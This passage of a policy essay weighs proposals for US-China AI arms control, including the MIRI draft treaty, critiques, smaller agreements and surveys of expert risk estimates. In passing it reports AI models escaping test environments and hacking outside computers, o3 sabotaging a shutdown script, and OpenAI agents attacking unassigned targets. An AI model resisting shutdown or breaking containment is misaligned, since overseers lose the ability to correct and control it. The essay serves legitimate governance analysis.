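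In Katzke and Futerman's hypothetical, a 10% risk isn't enough to stop the United States, which goes ahead because it fears that China will build superintelligence first. A worldwide halt would remove that fear if it worked, so the case for a ban depends heavily on the inspections. It also depends on leaders coming to share the experts' view. Scher and colleagues admit that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt. They believe that the political will would exist if leaders understood the risk, but they offer no plan for persuading a leader who has heard the warnings and thinks the experts are wrong.

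They also suggest making scientific agreement one condition for lifting the restrictions, in the form of an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work. The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement, which more than 700 people had signed when CyberScoop reported on it, similarly calls for no superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and in a manner the public supports. Under such a rule, the ban would stay in force for as long as experts disagreed about whether AI was safe, even if they never agreed that it was dangerous.

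This burden of proof is a clever way to deal with experts' widely differing estimates of the risk. But governments would have to accept it before signing, and a leader who puts the danger at 1% has little reason to do so.

Andrea Miotti, the founder of the non-profit ControlAI, argues for the same goal. Writing in Persuasion in June 2026, he argued that superintelligence would pursue its own objectives, so nobody could wield it as a weapon. He concluded that the United States should ban it at home and work with other countries on an international prohibition with a "trust but verify" regime. If an outsider tried to build it, members could respond with export controls, sanctions or intelligence cooperation. In September, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urged governments not to wait for another warning shot.

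Miotti's crucial premise is that no country has an interest in anyone, including itself, building something that could overpower every government's security forces. If leaders believe this, the two rivals already want the same thing and only need reassurance. But the premise is disputed, because a government that expects to control superintelligence sees it as a decisive advantage rather than a shared threat.

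He also points out that Western countries and like-minded democracies control the narrow supply chain for advanced chips. This should make monitoring easier, though the Chinese government might reasonably question whether the agreement amounted to a blockade.

### The MIRI draft, clause by clause

The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council and would at first be its only members. The council would act by consensus, and either country could veto the decisions of the technical body that did the daily work. In an emergency, the head of that body could change the FLOP limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could take part without signing, much as it accepts IAEA inspections without being a party to the NPT.

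**Training.** The draft sorts training runs by size.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring, using only techniques on an approved list |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model that predates the agreement | Banned |

The proposed upper limit on training computation is low enough that ten thousand chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would reach it in about 28 hours. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had passed it by mid-2025, including DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model trained with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. They chose a figure below the state of the art because nobody can predict at what size a model becomes dangerous, and because better methods will produce more capable models with the same computation. They cite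 the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the great powers scrap ships they already had, as a precedent. People could keep using existing models, since many are freely available and no government could recall them.

For training runs in the middle band, developers would hand over their code and give supervised access to their data before starting. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve each run on site and in writing. Either country's inspectors could therefore stop a company in the other from training a model well below today's frontier. Kissinger and Allison rejected proposals that would require leading states to subordinate their sovereignty, and this one would require them to give up a great deal of it.

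The agreement would give each country 120 days to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025, and put it in a declared facility open to inspection. Owners could keep their chips and go on running existing models. Governments would update their registers every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, and members would normally not sell chips to countries outside the agreement.

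The number 16 comes from the training limits. Scher and colleagues calculate that a cluster of that size would take about a week to reach the lower limit, 10²² FLOP, and two years to reach the upper limit, 10²⁴. Someone with a small hidden cluster could therefore easily break the lower limit, but would have to run the cluster for years to break the upper one.

Two years is a safe margin only if training methods stop improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. After four years at that rate, it would have fallen 81-fold, and the same 16 chips could produce the equivalent of today's 10²⁴ FLOP model in nine days. So the draft also restricts research on better general-purpose training methods, on training spread across scattered sites, and on faster or more efficient AI chips. Members could not fund,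 teach or publish research that the technical body had banned. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue.

To check this, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they worked, and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to watch. They concede that a handful of people working on a new approach with ordinary computers would be much harder to catch. They also accept that governments could abuse the power to monitor scientists and centralise chips, but argue that the present course is worse because it could leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence.

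A country accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The council could then demand more monitoring, take away hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member with credible evidence that somebody was working towards superintelligence could sabotage the project, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. The attacker would have to publish its reasons and stop once the threat was gone. The other members would promise in advance not to treat a measured attack as aggression.

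A country could withdraw from the treaty with a year's notice, but during that year it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. After withdrawing, it could still be attacked if it tried to build superintelligence.

The draft supplies much of what the founding texts left out. It includes a numerical limit, a way to check it, and a response to cheating. Anyone who rejects the draft has to say which clause is unnecessary, which is quite hard if the premise about extinction is right.

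### Other routes to binding rules

The historian Niall Ferguson argues for AI arms control without basing his case on a scientific consensus about extinction. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, a working paper for the Hoover Institution, Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled races, one between companies and one between superpowers. He compares them with the trade in prohibited narcotics and the nuclear competition of the late 1950s and early 1960s. He calls for a rapid move to détente, an easing of tension between the superpowers, based on AI arms control. He places those who want to stop AI development altogether at one extreme of the debate.

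The *Science* paper starts with national regulators, while Ferguson starts with the rivalry between states. He expects a calmer relationship between Washington and Beijing to reduce the pressure that makes American companies behave so badly. This has some appeal if, as he says, the US government has deliberately chosen not to regulate AI. But it is unclear how a president who won't restrain American companies would promise another country that they'll hold back. In June 2026, Ferguson saw little sign of an agreement.

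In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, Koh and Walton (2026) argue that warnings from company leaders demand urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. A government may find it harder to dismiss a warning from people who stand to profit from the technology, but the warning can't create a legal duty by itself. A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, so lawyers need a willing government as much as scientists do.

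Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, wants countries to act without waiting for a joint agreement. In *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), issued during the UN General Assembly in September, he asked every country to license AI companies, make executives criminally liable for significant harm, halt the most dangerous work, especially on AI that improves itself, and bar companies that fail basic safety requirements from its market. A country with a large market could apply real pressure by excluding companies, but it would have far less influence over a rival whose developers don't need its customers.

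On 13 October 2026, around 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Hinton and Bengio, asked for something narrower. Over the previous months AI models had escaped from poorly isolated test environments and broken into other organisations' computers. dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* quotes the three recommendations in the scientists' open letter:

- Organisations should immediately adopt reliable containment for models capable of cyberattacks, and at first keep them off outside networks by default.
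- An international body, set up in consultation with governments and experts, should standardise safe ways of giving such models wider access, and should have a mandate to record containment failures.
- Organisations must report security incidents involving these failures to the body, which would eventually make them public.

The signatories think voluntary commitments are not enough, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. But their letter doesn't give the proposed body legal power over companies, and its three recommendations don't limit how capable a model may become. Toby Walsh, a signatory at the University of New South Wales, compared the idea to how the aviation industry learns from accidents. He said countries could cooperate on reporting without all adopting the same regulations, according to عرب 48's *علماء يقترحون رقابة دولية لتوثيق إخفاقات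 خروج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة* (2026).

This letter requires less agreement among experts than a ban does. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign it, and says the recent incidents mainly show engineering failures rather than an existential danger. The signatories partly agree with him, calling some of the incidents "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", according to *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*. Someone who dismisses the risk of extinction can still want better containment and a public record of what went wrong. The MIRI draft, by contrast, depends on governments acting on a danger that nobody has yet seen.

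### Asking for trust where there is least

A worldwide halt would require the United States and China to rely on each other in the area where each most fears falling behind. Scher and colleagues reply that they designed the agreement for parties who don't trust each other. They reject voluntary chip registration because each government would assume that the other was hiding chips. The technical body would pass everything it learned, unfiltered, to both governments, which would compare it with their own intelligence. Whistleblowers and their families could claim asylum abroad. For more assurance, the two countries could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's chip clusters. Miotti responds in Persuasion that people were just as doubtful about stopping the spread of nuclear weapons.

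The MIRI reply is better than its critics might expect because it relies on evidence rather than goodwill. But the Executive Council must reach consensus to approve a surprise inspection of a suspicious site, so China and the United States could each veto inspections on their own territory. The council also needs consensus to find that anyone broke the rules. These procedures might work well against other countries, but between the two that matter most, enforcement would depend on what each could discover for itself and what it was prepared to do about it.

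Ultimately, a state could attack. Scher and colleagues cite precedents including the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, the 2025 air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites and the 1998 bombing of Iraq. Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons to retaliate with. An American missile strike on a data centre in China would require more trust from China than letting in inspectors would. China would have to believe that the United States had acted on honest evidence and would go no further, and then keep its promise not to respond.

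Scher and colleagues also sketch a gradual path, as a scenario, not a recommendation. The two leaders would begin with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would then set up secure communication channels, followed by annual confidential disclosures about high-consequence systems and advance notice of large training runs. They would negotiate limits and test inspections only after these steps. This looks much more like how the United States and the Soviet Union proceeded, and it would give each side a record of the other's behaviour before the stakes rose.

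It would also take time, and the same authors say there is little left. The longer governments wait, the more chips will spread and the less computation a dangerous model will need. Miotti thinks monitoring could become impossible within a few years. A treaty signed soon would have to work with very little trust between the two countries, but if they waited to build more, inspectors might be able to check much less.

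## The case against a treaty, and the case for smaller agreements

Waiting to build trust makes sense only if the American and Chinese governments could come to want the same thing. Some critics of a treaty think that the two governments never will, and that the United States should concentrate on winning. Others think the two countries can make each other safer without a treaty, and without first settling how dangerous AI is.

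### Why some expect any treaty to fail

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue against a treaty in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*. Michaela Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. Their first argument is political. They say the United States and China want different world orders, and each sees AI as a way to get the one it wants. A treaty wouldn't settle that conflict, so they expect China to take part only as far as its leaders think the treaty will give them an advantage.

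Dodge and Hochberg think China favours international rules on AI because it intends to cheat and because it is behind. American law would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies didn't have to. China lags especially in the most capable models and the hardware to run them, so it gains from anything that slows the United States while China carries on. Dodge and Hochberg compare the cheating they expect with Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles, which the other powers knew about and failed to punish, and with the Soviet Union's poor record of keeping arms-control agreements.

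As evidence of China's present conduct, they say it accepted the benefits of trade agreements while avoiding the obligations. They also cite an espionage campaign that Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, disclosed in November 2025. A Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to carry out 80 to 90% of the work against about 30 targets. The campaign is evidence that China will use AI against its rivals, but it is weaker evidence that China would break an arms-control agreement, since the United States and the Soviet Union spied on each other throughout the Cold War and still signed treaties.

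Dodge and Hochberg also think nobody could verify compliance with a treaty on AI, because the same model can write a legal brief or draft a phishing campaign, and an inspector would find no difference in the model. They say treating AI as a class of weapons is a category error, since AI is a general-purpose capability that depends on chips, factories, talent and electricity.

Dodge and Hochberg think that under a treaty the United States would give up part of its lead and some knowledge, because a country that stops working on a weapon learns less about it than one that secretly carries on. The United States might also lose control of its technology. President Eisenhower's 1953 Atoms for Peace proposal led to countries receiving nuclear technology and training for peaceful purposes, and some of both ended up in weapons programmes. Dodge and Hochberg expect China to use the World AI Cooperation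 Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025, to get AI technology for itself and its allies in a similar way.

So they want Washington to act alone, denying China, Russia, Iran and North Korea everything from chips and cloud access to software and skilled people, while American and allied companies move as quickly as possible. They cite estimates that the West's hold on the supply chain has a half-life of five to ten years.

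The argument about unequal enforcement is hard to dismiss. An American company that broke a treaty limit would have to worry about courts, journalists and its own staff, and a Chinese company under the party's protection would worry much less. But the evidence offered that nobody could enforce AI arms control mostly shows that people evade the existing chip controls. Singapore charged three men who had allegedly misstated the destination of servers, and Reuters found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking restricted chips through cloud services. This evasion counts at least as much against a policy of denying China chips. A treaty could give inspectors a right to enter Chinese data centres, which export controls don't.

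Dodge and Hochberg also don't explain what happens to a country that wins the race with a system it can't control. They report tests in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs, or in 7 of 100 when researchers had explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. They describe such systems as developing "a mind of their own", and then recommend going as quickly as possible. (According to a footnote, the AI model Claude 4.7 largely wrote the section containing those tests and the argument about inspectors, and the two authors edited it.)

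Dodge and Hochberg never estimate the chance of a catastrophe. If that chance is small, their policy follows fairly naturally from their view of China. But a president who accepted the 10% figure that Scher and colleagues cite would want a reason to prefer that risk to an imperfect treaty. Katzke and Futerman's example, in which the United States goes ahead because it fears being at China's mercy, provides a better reason than anything in Dodge and Hochberg's article.

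### Talking without binding anyone

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, agrees in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026) that binding, enforceable agreements are probably impossible for now. He calls his alternative "AI safety in parallel". Each country would keep developing AI and reduce the risks for its own sake, whatever the other did. Their officials would compare ways of testing for dangerous abilities, such as discovering new pathogens or evading a human operator's control, and warn each other about emerging threats. Private experts could discuss less sensitive subjects in unofficial "Track II" talks.

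Both countries have useful experience to offer. American researchers have worked on frontier safety for longer, while China has four years' experience of detailed AI regulation, including compulsory registration and testing of models. Sheehan opposes loosening export controls on chips in return for Chinese safety measures, because he thinks a government that adopted such measures as a favour wouldn't implement them properly.

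He doesn't expect either side to trust the other. If Chinese officials say they are testing for a danger, the Americans can't take their word for it. But he thinks each side can often tell from conversation whether the other has thought seriously about a risk. This is worth knowing in the assurance game, and technical talks are an easy way to find out. However, the talks only show what the officials in the room understand, and the leader who makes the decision may see the risk differently.

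In September 2026, the United States and China agreed on a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, calls these confidence-building measures rather than arms control, because neither includes verification or enforcement, and neither would restrain AI development or change the balance of power.

The main purpose of smaller agreements would be to make accidental escalation less likely. The United States and China are both bringing AI into military decision-making, and both worry about its influence on decisions to use nuclear weapons. Suppose an American AI system attacked Chinese networks without orders from Washington. A prompt call might stop Beijing from treating the attack as deliberate, if Beijing believed the caller. The two governments only need to share a desire to avoid an unintended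 war for such agreements to be possible, even if they disagree about the risk of extinction.

### What rivals can safely share

Any exchange of safety research might also help a rival build better AI. Sheehan suggests that if a technique makes a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, the United States would probably want even its adversaries to use it. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, tried to work out which kinds of research would pass a test like that. Bengio and Trager are among the authors. They consider whether joint work in each area would:

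- advance dangerous capabilities everywhere;
- help the rival in particular;
- expose other national secrets;
- give the rival an opportunity to do harm.

Verification research is a good area for rival states to cooperate on. A method for proving how much compute a training run used does little to improve anyone's AI, and both sides are more likely to trust a tool they built together. One side could hide a back door in the tool and use it to fake compliance, so Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

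Shared protocols are also good candidates for smaller agreements, because they mostly record what both sides already know. For example, states could agree on what counts as an AI incident and who should be told about one. However, a government might use the process to promote standards that favour its own companies.

Shared infrastructure and evaluations are riskier. Someone could use a joint computing cluster to develop a harmful system. Evaluators often use special techniques to get the best performance out of a model, and a rival could use them to improve its own models.

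This is awkward for Sheehan, who considers sharing tests for dangerous capabilities one of the most valuable things the talks could achieve. According to Bucknall and colleagues, two rivals could test for false or biased content without revealing secrets, but a test for cyberattack skills might require sensitive information. The tests that matter most for extreme risk are therefore among the hardest to share. Sheehan recognises the problem and would settle for discussing broader approaches to testing, which would teach each side less. Joint research on verification looks like a better place to start, and scientists could begin some of it before a summit. American and Chinese researchers already collaborate more than researchers from any other two countries, including on AI safety.

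### Restraint inside the laboratories

Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), specialists in nuclear proliferation, argue in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that treaties defining and limiting a capability suit AI poorly. They think the threat depends less on the model than on who uses it, what information it can access and which decisions it influences. They would start with the companies and seek restraint early, before armed forces adopt the technology and while a laboratory can still decide what to build and who may use it.

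In April 2026, their research centre brought more than 100 experts from government, universities and the AI industry to Asilomar in California, where scientists had discussed the risks of recombinant DNA in 1975. The organisers later issued seven principles, including that humans must keep meaningful control over the use of nuclear weapons and that AI developers must help govern risks before they materialise.

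These principles are voluntary, and Shaw and colleagues admit that many companies don't yet see nuclear and biological restraint as their responsibility. They defend the approach partly because it is faster than diplomacy. At the 2026 conference to review the NPT, negotiators removed all mention of AI from the draft and still failed to agree on a final document.

*AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (Herzog, Berke et al., 2026) begins with Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to restrict access to its Claude Mythos Preview model because the model could find and exploit unknown security flaws. Dodge and Hochberg cite the same decision as evidence that restraint only delays the spread of a dangerous capability. A delay is still useful if it gives people time to repair the flaws, but competitors don't have to show the same restraint.

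Companies' promises are easier to believe if outsiders can check them. This is the first of three steps that Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed in September. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, and he had become convinced that developers must slow down. AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had also attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack. His steps are:

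1. Every frontier AI company gives independent evaluators employee-like access, so that they can verify its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

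Amodei compares the evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties, and doubts that anyone can rely on the AI industry to restrain itself. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic induces others to race to superintelligence by racing there itself.

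In November, Amodei reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. He now wanted legislation to include them, along with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. A law with penalties would answer Karpf's objection inside the United States. It would reassure the Chinese government less, because that government would be relying on American evaluators to report on American companies.

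### Agreeing when to slow down

*The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) makes a similar point about evaluators. Shlomit Wagman, who used to run Israel's authority against money laundering and terrorist financing, thinks the two countries should negotiate over when to slow AI development rather than how fast it should move. They would agree in advance on warning signs, such as a rapid rise in the amount of AI research that AI does by itself, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, or an unusual jump in compute use. If these signs showed that a dangerous capability was approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, developers would slow or pause specified work before reaching it.

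This resembles the automatic rules in the *Science* paper, applied between states. It limits much less than the MIRI draft, since work could continue until the warning signs appeared. But it would need almost as much checking. An outsider might notice a new data centre, but probably only somebody inside a laboratory could tell how much of the research was being done by AI. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible. She wants detection to be likely enough, and the consequences of cheating serious enough, that each state is better off complying.

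Amodei's third step has the same difficulty. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would start with narrow agreements, such as a ban on AI assistance for biological weapons and a requirement to test powerful models before release. A more ambitious agreement might set a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. He thinks a full global pause is unlikely because it would be extremely difficult to verify. *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, a column in The New Indian Express, replies that even the speed limit can't be verified with present methods. Amodei models the limit on the missile ceilings of the 1970s, which could be checked by counting missiles from satellites, but nobody can measure a rate of self-improvement from outside.

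Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China. He argues that a wider American lead over the next three to five years could give both sides more room to negotiate limits later. Roussel and colleagues' model suggests that it would make only one side more willing. Under the same assumptions as before, suppose that the leader's chance of winning rises from 70% to 90%:

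| | Cost of losing control at which it will match a pause, if the leader has a 70% chance | If the leader has a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | About 0.5 times the value of a safe victory | Any cost |
| Laggard | About 2.6 times | About 3.7 times |

The United States would find it easier to pause, but China would need to be more afraid of losing control of AI before it paused too. If China fell far enough behind, its refusal to pause might matter less. Otherwise, Amodei's plan would depend on Chinese leaders coming to see AI as more dangerous. Scientists might be able to bring about this change, but export controls could not.

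### Whether small steps slow a race

Supporters of a treaty have most reason to object to the last column of this table.

| Proposal | What the parties exchange | What anyone checks | What stays unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheehan's parallel safety | Approaches to testing, warnings and experience of regulation | Nothing formally | All AI development |
| The channel and dialogue Lonergan discusses | Notice of incidents and views on risks | Nothing | All AI development and military use |
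| Bucknall and colleagues' joint research | Verification methods and shared protocols | The tools they develop | All AI development |
| Shaw and colleagues' Asilomar process | Expertise, among companies, governments and weapons specialists | Nothing | Whatever companies and states choose to build |
| Wagman's pact | Agreed warning signs and promises to brake | Whether the signs have appeared and developers have braked | Everything before the signs appear |
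| Amodei's three steps | Commitments on safety and, later, on particular dangers | Companies' safety practices; checks between states are unsettled | Progress within any agreed speed limit |

The Toda Peace Institute has replied to Amodei that if the risks are as large as he says, governance must extend beyond a coalition of democracies. It calls for a UN process on verification and an international body with authority to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary.

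Treaty advocates can object even more strongly to hotlines, because two governments can use one to discuss an accident and then go straight back to racing. A hotline that did only this would not change any payoff in the worked example, and it might use up time that Scher and colleagues think is already short.

Cooperation on safety could make a treaty harder to get. In the worked example, suppose shared safety methods cut the chance of catastrophe if one state races from 2.5% to 1%. Before, a leader would have held back if he was confident enough that his rival would too. Now he would race whatever the rival did. If the two states were going to race anyway, the safety methods would raise each one's expected payoff from -2 to -0.5. But if they had been about to agree on restraint, they would be worse off, because each would lose an outcome worth 3. The case for Sheehan's approach therefore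 depends heavily on his judgement that a binding agreement is out of reach.

Advocates of small steps usually argue that they build habits and tools that a later limit would need. The think tank IFP recommends that Washington use its dialogue with Beijing to develop joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities, and to prepare verification measures. It calls this creating "option value". In the Joint Verification Experiment, the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on ways to verify limits on nuclear tests. Bucknall and colleagues say this helped arms-control agreements to progress.

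Even an incident channel could help, because the two governments would have to decide what counts as an incident, and a series of alarming reports might change a sceptical leader's mind.

This answer is more convincing for joint work on verification than for general exchanges of views. Sheehan concedes that his approach might not be enough, and says that governments would then have to adapt quickly. They would be much more likely to succeed if their scientists had already built and tested the tools for checking compliance with a limit.

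## How far experts agree, and on what

Scher and colleagues defend their draft treaty partly by claiming "a broad consensus in the field" that AI with the wrong aims threatens catastrophe. Their evidence includes a 2023 survey in which 38% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. That share is alarming, but the other 62% gave a lower chance.

Experts can agree that an extreme risk exists, on how likely it is, on how the catastrophe would happen, or on what governments should do about it. A researcher can agree with colleagues on any one of these points and disagree on the rest.

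### The largest survey

Katja Grace's research project AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences and in leading journals since 2016. It published its latest results, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024, after emailing 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues the year before.

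For the main question, respondents gave the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". This includes a future in which people survive but permanently lose power. The figures for the previous round come from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023); *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues; and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which reuses the question.

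| | October 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents analysed | 2,778 | 1,580 |
| Response rate | 15% | 10% |
| Median probability of extinction or similar | 5% | 10% |
| Mean probability | 16.2% | 18.3% |
| Year by which machines have an even chance of beating humans at every task | 2047 | 2042 |

The median doubled, but respondents favour round numbers, so it can jump like this without many of them changing their minds. The mean rose by only about two percentage points. Across three versions of the question in the latest round, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

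Nine in ten of the people AI Impacts invited to its survey didn't reply. Grace and colleagues found in 2023 that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, which makes a skewed sample less likely but doesn't show whether the people in each group who were worried about AI were more likely to take part. AI Impacts also thinks it reached too few people at the frontier companies, which now publish less at the venues where it finds participants.

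The wording of a question also affects the answers. Respondents expected machines to have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042, but an even chance of automating every occupation only by 2098. AI Impacts doesn't know why these dates, which are hard to reconcile, are 56 years apart. Wording made less difference to the answers about extinction. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, everyone who finished the 2023 survey was asked two of four variants of a question about outcomes of this kind, and the variants got similar answers. This shows that the researchers were fairly consistent, though they could all be wrong about an event with no precedent.

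In RAI UK's survey of more than 4,000 researchers, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, only 3% said that a threat to human existence was what worried them most. Malicious use came first, with 11%. This doesn't refute the AI Impacts figures, because a person can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry more about misinformation, which is already here. The two surveys also used different samples and methods, as Portfolio notes.

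In a 2025 survey, Severin Field asked 111 AI experts more directly whether technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 78% agreed. So most researchers seem to accept that an extreme risk exists, even if it isn't their main concern at work.

### No shared number

The extinction-risk estimates that newspapers reported in September 2026 came from people inside AI companies. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads work there on aligning AI with human values, then put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

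Other estimates soon followed. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) lists some of them, with their conditions, in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50%, without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, provided there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These figures can't be meaningfully averaged because they are estimates of different things. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reported that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, gave no figure but spoke of "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

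Hinton was more candid than most about where such numbers come from. He told the BBC that a 10% chance within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate" but that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to the International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. A government can treat his estimate as a reason for caution but not as a measurement, and an official who wants to ignore the warning will quote his caveat.

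Discussion doesn't seem to bring experts' estimates of AI risk much closer together. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics spend weeks discussing each other's arguments. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. Both groups were informed and trying to understand each other, and we can't expect as much of two rival governments.

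The same institute now runs a standing panel of AI experts, which mostly forecasts outcomes that can later be checked. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert gave an even chance that by 2030 AI would succeed at least 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, gave the same odds for 2028, and the public for 2037. The experts and superforecasters are much closer on this question than the two groups were on catastrophe. But the panel's experts disagree sharply among themselves about bigger achievements. Wladawsky-Berger reports that the most optimistic quarter of them gave an 81% chance that AI will solve, or substantially help solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040, while the least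 optimistic quarter gave a 30% chance.

The Forecasting Research Institute has also had to correct one of its headline figures. It had reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of very rapid AI progress by 2030. According to a discussion of the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the experts had actually predicted what share of the panel would later say that such progress had happened. These are different quantities, because an expert can be sure of what will happen and still expect her colleagues to disagree about it. If professional forecasters can make this mistake, ministers reading a summary probably will too.

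### Different routes to catastrophe

Most accounts of how AI could kill very large numbers of people describe either systems that escape control or humans who misuse them, according to the Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?* AI researchers worry more about misuse. In the latest AI Impacts survey, as reported by Portfolio, roughly 70% said that dangerous groups getting hold of powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals and 83% for misinformation. In a Cybernews poll of 103 researchers in October 2026, reported in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, most respondents also placed the major risks in how people would use AI and in its effects on society. But 64% thought it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major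 risk to humanity within five years.

Specialists also disagree about individual steps. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project told Scripps News, in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, that he could easily imagine a much smarter AI tricking a human into building and releasing a deadly virus. Eric Xing, who holds doctorates in microbiology and computer science, replied that a design is only the beginning. Xing said that each step must be done in the right order, at the right temperature and in the right environment, and that if this were easy, drug design would be easy too. This argument is quite strong against today's systems, but weaker against a system that could run thousands of experiments or direct a competent laboratory through its failures.

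Among the possible routes to extreme risk, AI that builds better AI has gained attention fastest. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) is based on interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. University researchers were more doubtful than those in frontier laboratories that it would lead to explosive growth.

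Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, explain when progress would accelerate if AI systems did all the research. Each improvement would add to the automated workforce that makes the next one, but good ideas would also get harder to find. The balance depends on r, which is roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. Estimates from past data put r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, AI would be advancing ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

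Compute may well be another obstacle to an intelligence explosion. If experiments need proportionally more compute as the largest training runs grow, the explosion can't happen through software alone, but Chan and colleagues say the public evidence doesn't settle whether they do. AI companies hold much of the missing data. This disagreement is more hopeful than the one over extinction, because a government could reduce it by requiring companies to report how they divide their spending between people, experiments and automated research.

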